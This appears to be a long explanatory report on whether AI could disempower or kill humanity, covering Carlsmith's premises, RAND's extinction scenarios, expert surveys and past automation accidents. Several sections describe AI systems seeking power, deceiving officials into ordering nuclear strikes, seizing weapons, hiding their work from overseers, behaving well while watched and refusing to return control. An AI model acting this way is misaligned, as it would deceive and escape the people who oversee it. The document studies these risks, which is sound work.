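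### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith uses the argument from instrumental subgoals to estimate the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He breaks the question into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, and Carlsmith published their estimates beside his own.

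| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build systems that are highly capable, plan ahead and understand power | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Versions that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
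| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

None of Carlsmith's premises involves a person who wants or orders harm. He leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power, so his argument covers only harm that comes from a system's own flawed objectives. The argument still depends on companies choosing to build and deploy the systems, sometimes knowing the risk.

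Because the estimate is a product, changing one premise's probability changes the total in the same proportion. If premise 3 rises from 40% to 80%, the total doubles to 10.3%. If premise 5 falls to the superforecasters' 5%, the total drops to 0.6%. Treating premise 1 as certain gives 7.9%, and treating premise 6 as certain gives only 5.4%, because Carlsmith was already nearly sure of it. These calculations keep the other probabilities fixed, which may be unrealistic, since someone who learned that safe systems were very hard to build might also expect worse failures after deployment.

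The two sets of forecasts are close through premise 4, where their running products are 13.5% and 10.4%. These are the probabilities they give to AI systems causing more than a trillion dollars of damage without anyone telling them to. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and well below the $16 trillion that one estimate gives for Covid-19 in the United States. The forecasts differ much more on whether damage on that scale would grow into the loss of all human control.

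These figures are all uncertain. Carlsmith's estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. The superforecasters' direct estimate of the overall probability was 1%, about five times the result of multiplying their estimates for each premise, as Carlsmith notes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, or may avoid very high numbers, and either habit makes the result too low when many estimates are multiplied. Carlsmith tried to check for this with a shorter, three-premise version of the argument and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to his own answers.

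*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to Carlsmith's framing, which focuses on what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen rather than what must go right for people to reach lasting safety. If safety required five independent things to go right, each with a 90% probability, the chance of all five going right would be only 59%. Multiplying probabilities cannot show which framing fits, because that depends on whether safety is the normal state of affairs or something people must achieve.

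### Luuk's condition for a fast catastrophe

Carlsmith's argument allows for decades. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, considers a catastrophe that unfolds in minutes to a couple of weeks. He uses four quantities. Intelligence (*I*) is how efficiently a system picks out hypotheses that prove correct, given what it already knows. Knowledge (*K*) is the usable information relevant to the catastrophic act. Control (*C*) covers the actions that the system has the permission and means to take. Competence (*P*) is its ability to bring about large effects reliably. A star marks the level of each that a catastrophe needs, and *Z*\* stands for the outcome, in which the system gains the power to reshape the world. The conditions are:

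- **T1.** A superintelligent system exists (*I* ≥ *I*\*).
- **T2a.** It has enough knowledge at the start (*K* ≥ *K*\*). **T2b** is the opposite case.
- **T3a.** It acquires the missing knowledge fast.
- **T4a.** It turns knowledge into catastrophic control fast (*C* ≥ *C*\*).
- **T5.** Enough control and enough knowledge together give catastrophic competence (*P* ≥ *P*\*).
- **T6a.** The system quickly turns that competence to catastrophic ends.

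With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ⇒ for "implies", the proposition reads:

T1 ∧ (T2a ∨ (T2b ∧ T3a)) ∧ T4a ∧ T5 ∧ T6a ⇒ *Z*\*

The proposition follows almost directly from the definitions. Knowledge leads to control, the two together give competence, and, by T6a, competence leads to the outcome. So it helps people find the step on which they disagree, rather than showing that a fast catastrophe is likely.

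Luuk calls T6a "misuse", meaning conduct by the system itself rather than by a human abuser. The condition holds whether a person gave the harmful order or a flawed goal produced the same behaviour. In the proposition, Luuk assumes this step without explaining how it would come about.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Luuk says. An experiment might set off a runaway process that no system was aiming at, or the harm might take years. Blocking one step would therefore prevent harm by this route but not by others.

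Luuk's case for restricting control therefore needs separate support, and he bases it on a formula for a system's impact, *IKC* + *KC* + *C*. Every term contains *C*, for control, so a system with no control has no impact, however intelligent it is. An ignorant system can still do great harm if it has great control. Luuk offers the formula to organise the argument, not as a measured law.

Luuk also ran simulations in which a system searches for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. Even a system that chose hypotheses perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, like physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when they ran at digital speed. In the digital case, compulsory delays for authorisation cut a superintelligent system's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. These results follow partly from the model's assumption that every system takes the same time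 per test. Luuk concedes that a purely digital attack could escape the limit, because its trials run quickly and it may face no physical obstacles.

### The case that human decisions stay decisive

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind many of these arguments. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, they accept that AI's impact may be large but object that both utopians and pessimists treat it as "akin to a separate species".

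On this view, an AI system's capability does not by itself give it power, because it can move money, cancel a contract or open a valve only if people have connected it and given it permission. People can extend that permission in stages, starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm, and refuse further permission to a system that behaves badly. They also have reasons to be careful, since customers leave, regulators intervene and courts award damages when systems cause harm. Safety then depends on ordinary decisions about access and supervision, which people can make well without knowing how to give a machine perfect goals.

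In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products people build with it, the first use of those products, and the slower changes that follow as people adapt. He sees a large gap between models and useful products. If each stage takes years, people have time to find failures and revoke permissions.

Several people who worry more about AI accept parts of this. Luuk thinks control matters more than intelligence and points out that leaders of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting a powerful state. Carlsmith gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expects early warnings and thinks companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. The superforecasters' 5% estimate for premise 5 fits the view that people would regain control after a serious failure.

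The position does not imply that AI is safe. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer a critic who expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many fields and wants to restrict what companies may release. They prefer to make society more resilient, though they admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

Opponents dispute the inference that slow change will keep humans in control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on a forum, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The argument from competition is a more direct objection. A hospital may be free to keep its human buyers, but if rivals that use agents cut their costs by a tenth, keeping those buyers could be so expensive that the freedom has little effect.

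A person's presence in the process can also give a misleading impression of human control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against the "moral crumple zone", where an organisation places a human expert in a chain of decisions to take the blame, without giving them real control over the result.

### Evidence that would count against each claim

Most of the premises on both sides are empirical, but some rest on definitions or values.

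| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems exploit the gap between a target and the real aim | Empirical | More capable systems cheat less, even when cheating pays and nobody is watching |
| Power is useful for almost any goal | Close to true by definition | Very little |
| Systems with flawed goals will therefore seek power | Empirical | Strong planners leave useful power alone across many realistic tests |
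| Automated systems can amplify one another's errors faster than people can act | Empirical, and different in each industry | Limits and automatic halts contain the error in trials with many systems |
| Competition forces people to hand over decisions for good | Empirical, but slow to test | Cautious firms keep their customers, and organisations take decisions back when they want to |
| Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe | Partly a value judgement | No experiment could settle it |
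| People give systems power only as fast as the systems prove reliable | Empirical | Organisations grant wide powers before testing, or find that they cannot withdraw them |

People on each side can defend their view in a way that no evidence could count against. Carlsmith suggests that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment, because open power-seeking would risk detection. If so, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety. Researchers can test this argument only if they can examine systems that have no sign that they are being watched, or can find signs of such planning inside a system.

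If every handover counts as a free choice, the claim that people choose how much power to delegate means only that somebody made an enabling decision. To matter to the argument, it has to mean that people could have refused without unbearable consequences and could still reverse the decision.

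## Scenario studies of whether AI could cause human extinction

An AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage, or take power from people permanently, and still leave most of them alive. To cause extinction, it would have to reach remote islands and mountain villages as well as cities, and leave too few survivors anywhere to rebuild a population. In May 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the American research organisation RAND (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon) published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could do this.

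### RAND's hypothesis and its three scenarios

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer writes that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute this. But the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario that only might lead to extinction doesn't count against it. The study could therefore fail to refute the hypothesis even if the danger were considerable.

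The RAND researchers asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They doubted that forecasts of the probability of extinction were much use to policymakers, so they tried to work out in detail how it might happen. For each of three threats commonly regarded as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change), they considered what an AI would have to do and what would stand in its way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their verdicts.

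| Scenario | Could the threat itself kill everyone? | Could AI bring this about? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The team found no plausible way |
| Engineered disease | Possibly, if something also killed the isolated survivors | The team could not say that it was likely, but "cannot rule out the possibility" |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Yes | Unclear what AI would contribute |

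Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions could not hit everyone, the fallout could not cover all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its hypothesis. The refutation is only potential because a group of people might do the same without AI.

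The team considered three ways in which AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, and people play a different part in each.

| Route to nuclear use | Enabling decision | Harmful instruction | Harmful intent | Final authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government gives AI a part in launch decisions | Yes | Not if the system can launch by itself | Not necessarily | Not if the system can launch by itself |
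| AI deceives officials into ordering a strike | Yes | Yes | Towards an enemy, but not towards humanity | Yes |
| AI takes control of weapons without permission | Yes | No | No | No |

A deceived official gives the order, approves of it and wants to cause harm, but would have done none of this with accurate information. So the fact that a person gave the order does not prove that a person started the event. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that the RAND team took both deception and unauthorised control seriously as routes to nuclear war. The team was reassuring only about the last step, from nuclear winter to extinction.

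### How many people would survive

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a disaster that kills a share *d* of them leaves 8.3 billion × (1 − *d*) survivors.

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99996% | About 3,300 |

Vermeer uses the 99.99% case to show how hard extinction is. It would leave 830,000 people alive, and he estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Past epidemics with lower death rates provide partial evidence. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, reports an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, and that population survived. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population.

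The number of survivors is a crude measure, because it also matters where they are. Suppose a disease reaches everybody and spares one person in 10,000 at random. A city of ten million then has 1,000 survivors, who might find one another. A town of 20,000 has two, and most villages have none. Now suppose the disease kills everyone it reaches, but one person in 10,000 lives in a place it never reaches. The total is 830,000 in both cases, but in the second, whole communities survive with their children, tools and skills.

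This second case is why the RAND team paid so much attention to isolation. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would not cause extinction if some communities cut themselves off, as Vermeer thinks they inevitably would. An AI would then have to find those communities and kill them in some other way. But isolation protects a community only if it is already remote or hears the warning in time. A hundred communities of 50 people would also total 5,000, enough to meet Vermeer's minimum, but that would help little if the communities could never reach each other.

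According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks, hoped to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. If Vermeer's minimum is right, the species could have recovered even if the cult had succeeded. The most extreme human intent in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review was therefore to cause a catastrophe just short of extinction.

Hunger would cause much of the death toll in a nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities and industrial sites blocks sunlight for years, and harvests fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team's estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Another team predicts less soot and a milder outcome. Even the higher estimate leaves roughly 3 billion people alive. A nuclear winter would also be less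 severe than the effects of the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and researchers disagree about whether even a meteor like that would kill everyone, which is a fairly strong reason to expect survivors.

Famine also has a limit that disease lacks, because each death leaves more food for the living. A single day's food for 8.3 billion people would feed 830,000 for 10,000 days, or about 27 years. This generously assumes that the food does not spoil and that the survivors can reach it. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses, warns that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if deliveries of food and power stopped. Stored food could sustain a small population for a while, but the survivors would have to grow or catch their own once it ran out.

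A small surviving population might also die in a later disaster. The RAND team warned that the risk of extinction could remain high even if enough people survived to sustain the species, because they would be so vulnerable. It added that a capable attacker might combine several methods. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks disasters are more dangerous in combination, since a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid. He still thinks total extinction would be very hard to reach.

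One estimate in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, puts the annual probability of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. The researcher Seth Baum objects that this record is weak evidence about the risk to a modern civilisation whose parts depend so heavily on one another. It is even weaker evidence about the risk from an intelligent attacker, which, unlike an asteroid, could look for survivors and change its methods when some people find shelter.

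### Four requirements, and the claim about accidents

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical factories;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep working after the people who maintain it are dead.

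They thought the attempt would fail if any one was missing. Current systems do not seem to have them all. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cited that year's International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, these systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, avoiding oversight and resisting shutdown.

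An AI attacking humanity would have to survive without people, which makes the attack partly self-defeating. As people died, power stations and data centres would lose their staff. The RAND team expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to "almost certainly shut down" before the last communities were dead. Capable robots would remove this obstacle. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks they may not be far off, and argues that an AI could hire people until then. Hired people might help begin an attack, but they could not keep the machines running once it had killed them.

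Researchers also disagree about whether an AI would need human help at the start. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that a much more capable system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, suggests that an automated laboratory might make the person unnecessary. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that either would be easy, because each step of such work depends on getting the others right. In Larsen's scenario, the person would neither know about the harm nor intend it, but the AI would need their help, so there would be a chance for intervention.

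Vermeer says that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident", meaning that each would take a long and difficult effort by something that was trying to kill everyone. Similarly, according to the report, extinction would not be plausible in the three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". But the actor can be a machine, and Vermeer grants that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally".

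Taken together, these statements describe a sequence that could begin with a company training a system for ordinary commercial purposes. Through some flaw in training, the system acquires an objective that includes human extinction, and it then pursues that objective deliberately. The company made an enabling decision, but no person gave a harmful instruction, wanted the harm or approved it. If an accident is harm that no person intended, this is an accident, even though the system acted deliberately after training. The RAND finding counts against extinction by simple blunder, such as a mistaken missile launch, but it does not imply that a person must first intend harm.

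An AI also probably would not need to have extinction as its objective to cause it. In the scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction, a highly capable system treats human oversight as an obstacle and alters the environment on a huge scale for its own purposes. People die because the system is indifferent to them, much as insects die when builders clear a field. The RAND team rejected a similar possibility for its climate scenario, arguing that nobody could heat the planet that much unintentionally because the work would have to be hidden from human observers.

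That argument is not quite conclusive, because a system might hide its work to avoid being stopped, whether or not it wanted people dead, and avoiding interference is useful for many goals. How well indifference explains extinction depends on the method. A change to the whole atmosphere would reach isolated communities without the system having to find them, but a disease would not, so the system would need a reason to hunt down the last survivors. The RAND requirement therefore seems sound for disease but too strict for changes to the planet, because a system could make the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing some other objective.

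### The objection from loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory's more basic objection is that conquerors rarely kill everybody. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants and surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. That was about 0.01% of the population, and the same share of today's world would be about a million people. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any period.

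The comparison is limited because the figure covers only the bombing, not the preceding days of fighting, and because the Dutch faced an army that already occupied much of their country. They also surrendered to people who wanted living subjects and could accept a surrender. One country's experience is weak evidence for what would make nearly 200 governments give in. On the other hand, foreign armies freed the Netherlands in 1945, and after a worldwide defeat there would be nobody outside to do so.

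A commenter under the Observatory's post defended the RAND team, arguing that it had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone and that the objection changed the standard for judging the study. The reply was that control makes killing easier, since a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another. This reply is strong because an AI that already ruled would meet three of the four requirements. It would have the physical systems, could command human help with little need to hide, and could take decades to build self-maintaining machines before harming anyone. Only its objective would remain in doubt. The obstacles that Vermeer describes would therefore be much weaker if people had already lost control of their societies.

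The Observatory also objects that the team studied only three routes and gave no reason to expect a future AI to keep to them. It thinks that trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than the researchers is an unpromising method. Other lists include more routes. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI scientists, includes destructive competition of the kind in the Production Web story. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies not yet developed may be the greatest direct risk of extinction.

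But an appeal to unknown methods is hard to test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. If every obstacle Vermeer finds can be dismissed by saying that a cleverer system would get around it, no study could count against the danger. The RAND approach at least produces claims that others can check, such as how much ash the world's warheads could raise, but examining three routes to extinction cannot rule out others.

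In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a mathematical model, which he built with Moon, of how people might lose the power to make collective decisions without anyone having to die. The model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups choose, in which a coalition is decisive if its members' agreement settles the question. In a committee of nine that votes by majority, any five members are decisive. If AI systems gain four of the seats and vote together, they need only one human ally to decide a vote.

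Boudreaux and Moon call this *AI enfranchisement*. They distinguish it from *disenfranchisement*, in which an organisation automates a decision and removes people from it, and from *agenda control*, in which people keep every vote but AI chooses the options they see. Agenda control would be the hardest to notice, because people wouldn't know which options had been left out. Besides the loss of human skills, Boudreaux gives two reasons why people might never recover their power: the systems may refuse to return it, and removing AI from so many institutions may cost too much. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide.

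This work and the 2025 study answer different questions. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon give good reasons to think that any attacker would find it extremely difficult to kill everyone while humans still govern the world. They do not show how likely an AI is to try, whether it could take power first, or whether life under it would be tolerable. They also reveal little about who would begin the attack, because they focus on physical capabilities, and a flawed AI and a murderous person would face many of the same obstacles. The Observatory considers this a merit, since a sufficiently capable system is dangerous whether an AI or a person begins the attack.

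For the same reason, Vermeer's main recommendations work no matter who starts the event. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, and better surveillance for pandemics. He also supports research on AI safety but opposes halting AI development, arguing that people value its benefits and that the danger is highly uncertain. The Observatory thinks this amounts to waiting and seeing. They disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable, which can't be settled by calculating how many people would survive.

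### What expert forecasts add

Many experts offer probabilities of human extinction from AI, though scenario studies do not produce them. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

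That week Paul Christiano, the researcher who in 2019 described a gradual loss of control, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026). The article's headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, refers to extinction, but people might survive the loss of control Christiano described.

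Surveys often ask about human extinction and permanent disempowerment together. AI Impacts has run a large survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the results of the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. One version of the question asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and some very high ones raised the mean well above the median.

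In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports results from a December 2024 survey, probably the fourth AI Impacts round. A quarter of the researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median estimate was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The median is twice that of 2023, but differences in the respondents or the exact question could account for some of the increase.

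In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The question was only about deaths, and about 7.5 billion people could still be alive afterwards. The experts answered once for a future in which AI remains a capable assistant and once for a future in which, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

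| Who answered | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date given | Median 5% |
| Researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | No date given | Median 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 10% |
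| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |

Several of these figures are close to 10%, but they don't corroborate one another because they concern different events over different periods. The panel's estimates are also conditional on the speed of AI progress. Someone who considered only rapid and slow progress, and thought them equally likely, would combine the estimates into 6%. In the rapid case, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

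Survey results can depend heavily on who responds and how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, and that different wordings produce substantially different answers. For example, audience members surveyed before a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey, about three times the researchers' figure. They had chosen to attend, and their question added the condition that AI development continued "unimpeded".

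Even a reliable probability of extinction would not show who starts the event. Suppose three researchers all answer 10% in a survey. One expects a terrorist to use AI to make a weapon, another expects a system with a flawed objective to seize power, and a third expects competing companies to gradually hand control to AI. They give the same answer but disagree about whether any person has to want the harm and about what might prevent it.

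*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey that put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers and also asked each model to choose the most likely primary cause from four categories, including loss of control and competition. Asking about causes separately is a better design for this purpose, but the answers are not independent evidence about the future. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including many arguments about AI risk and the published survey results themselves.

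The Forecasting Research Institute asked people about causes, but for events much smaller than extinction, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert thought such an event 62% likely, and the median superforecaster 70%. They most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate human weaponization of AI ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. The "cyberattack" category does not specify whether a person ordered the attack, so the ranking does not neatly separate harm that people intend from harm that they don't. The ranking may also be a poor guide to extinction, because a faulty power grid can kill 50 people without any person or machine trying to hurt them, but it does not threaten people who live beyond its reach.

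## Past accidents and near misses in automated systems

Automated systems have already caused deaths and large losses that nobody wanted, and false alarms from two of them might have led to nuclear war. None of these systems was an AI agent. But official investigators reconstructed several of the events in detail, one almost second by second, so six cases from 1979 to 2012 are unusually good evidence about which human decision came first, whether anyone ordered or intended the harm, and what stopped it.

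### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, indicated a mass Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers had doubts from the start because tension with the Soviet Union was low and radar sites detected no missiles. Another of the group's accounts says that missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and an airborne command post took off without the president. Other accounts deny that any nuclear forces raised their alert. After six minutes, satellite data had still not confirmed an attack, and leaders decided against retaliation.

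*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced the alarm to test data that had entered the live warning computers by mistake. The enabling decision was to test software on the live warning system, and NORAD afterwards built a separate test site for $16 million. Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, calls this a distortion, because the data came from attack-simulation software then under test. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault, which might have been human error, computer error or both. Investigators therefore identified the enabling decision but never established exactly what went wrong on the day.

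GAO found that senior officers held five conferences between October 1979 and June 1980 to assess a possible attack. A falling rocket body set off one, a Soviet training launch set off another, and a faulty component caused the two in June. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

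On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for the country's early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, which the military had put into service before it was reliable, and ground radars had detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as burning rocket engines.

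The Soviet government never published an inquiry, so this story rests mainly on what Petrov and other officers later recalled. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders were unlikely to launch on a satellite warning alone. If so, Petrov was one safeguard among several, and a mistake by him might not have started a war.

Nobody ordered or wanted either false alarm. Both times, the people on duty also had separate radars, which showed no missiles. Their caution would have been harder to justify if the radars had shown missiles too. Researchers have since looked for the same caution in language models that play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises.

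### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify and engage targets with little human help. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles.

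The board's report describes several human decisions behind this. The designers had made the system largely automatic because it might face heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. An electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. The batteries also had poor links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters, so a Patriot crew, unlike the officers at NORAD, might have no second source to consult.

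The AI Incident Database, which collects reports such as The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the Navy pilot's death as following human approval to fire. US Central Command said that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The people involved meant to destroy an enemy missile. Like the officials in RAND's nuclear scenario, they acted on false information, but in their case it did not come from deliberate deception. Their approval was a poor safeguard because it depended on the same faulty classification as the automatic system, and because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over other evidence.

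Patriot's error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per flight or per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriot shot down roughly one flight in 20,000. But Iraq fired only nine missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. The batteries engaged all nine missiles and the two aircraft, so friendly aircraft made up 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. A system that rarely mistakes a friend for an enemy can still make a large share of its attacks on friends if it encounters thousands of friends for every enemy.

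Nothing stopped either Patriot shooting in time. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more human control over major actions. It also judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, since none of the nine attacking missiles did any damage. More human control might have saved the airmen, but in a heavy attack it could also lead to deaths by slowing the response.

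### The Morris worm and Knight Capital

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet without permission. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to show how weak the network's security was and tried to make the program hard to notice. Too many copies would slow a computer down, so the program checked whether one was already running. Morris feared that administrators would block the program by making their computers always report a copy, so he made it install itself one time in seven even when a computer reported one.

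Morris badly underestimated how often copies of his worm would reach the same computer. A computer reached 70 times would gain about ten extra copies even if it always reported that it already had one. Computers at universities, military sites and research centres slowed to a halt or crashed. A common but rough estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm's code and distributed fixes within days.

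Morris ordered the break-ins but apparently did not want the crashes. The court held that the law required intent to enter the computers without permission, but not intent to cause damage. In the terms of the oxygen example, he gave a harmful instruction whose main harm he did not intend.

No one at the American stockbroker Knight Capital intended any wrongdoing. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's servers still held an old trading program that the company had stopped using in 2003. The program relied on a counter to detect when it had completed a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest the old program. In July 2012, the company installed new software that reused the signal that had once switched the old program on. A technician did not install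 the new software on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

When the market opened on 1 August 2012, seven of Knight Capital's eight servers worked correctly. The eighth ran an old program that no longer counted filled shares and so kept sending orders. Within about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

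Knight's staff had the authority and several chances to stop the harm. An internal system sent them 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge volume of shares building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the system went on trading. They misunderstood the problem, and one attempted repair made it worse by removing the new software from the seven good servers, which then began to run the old program as well.

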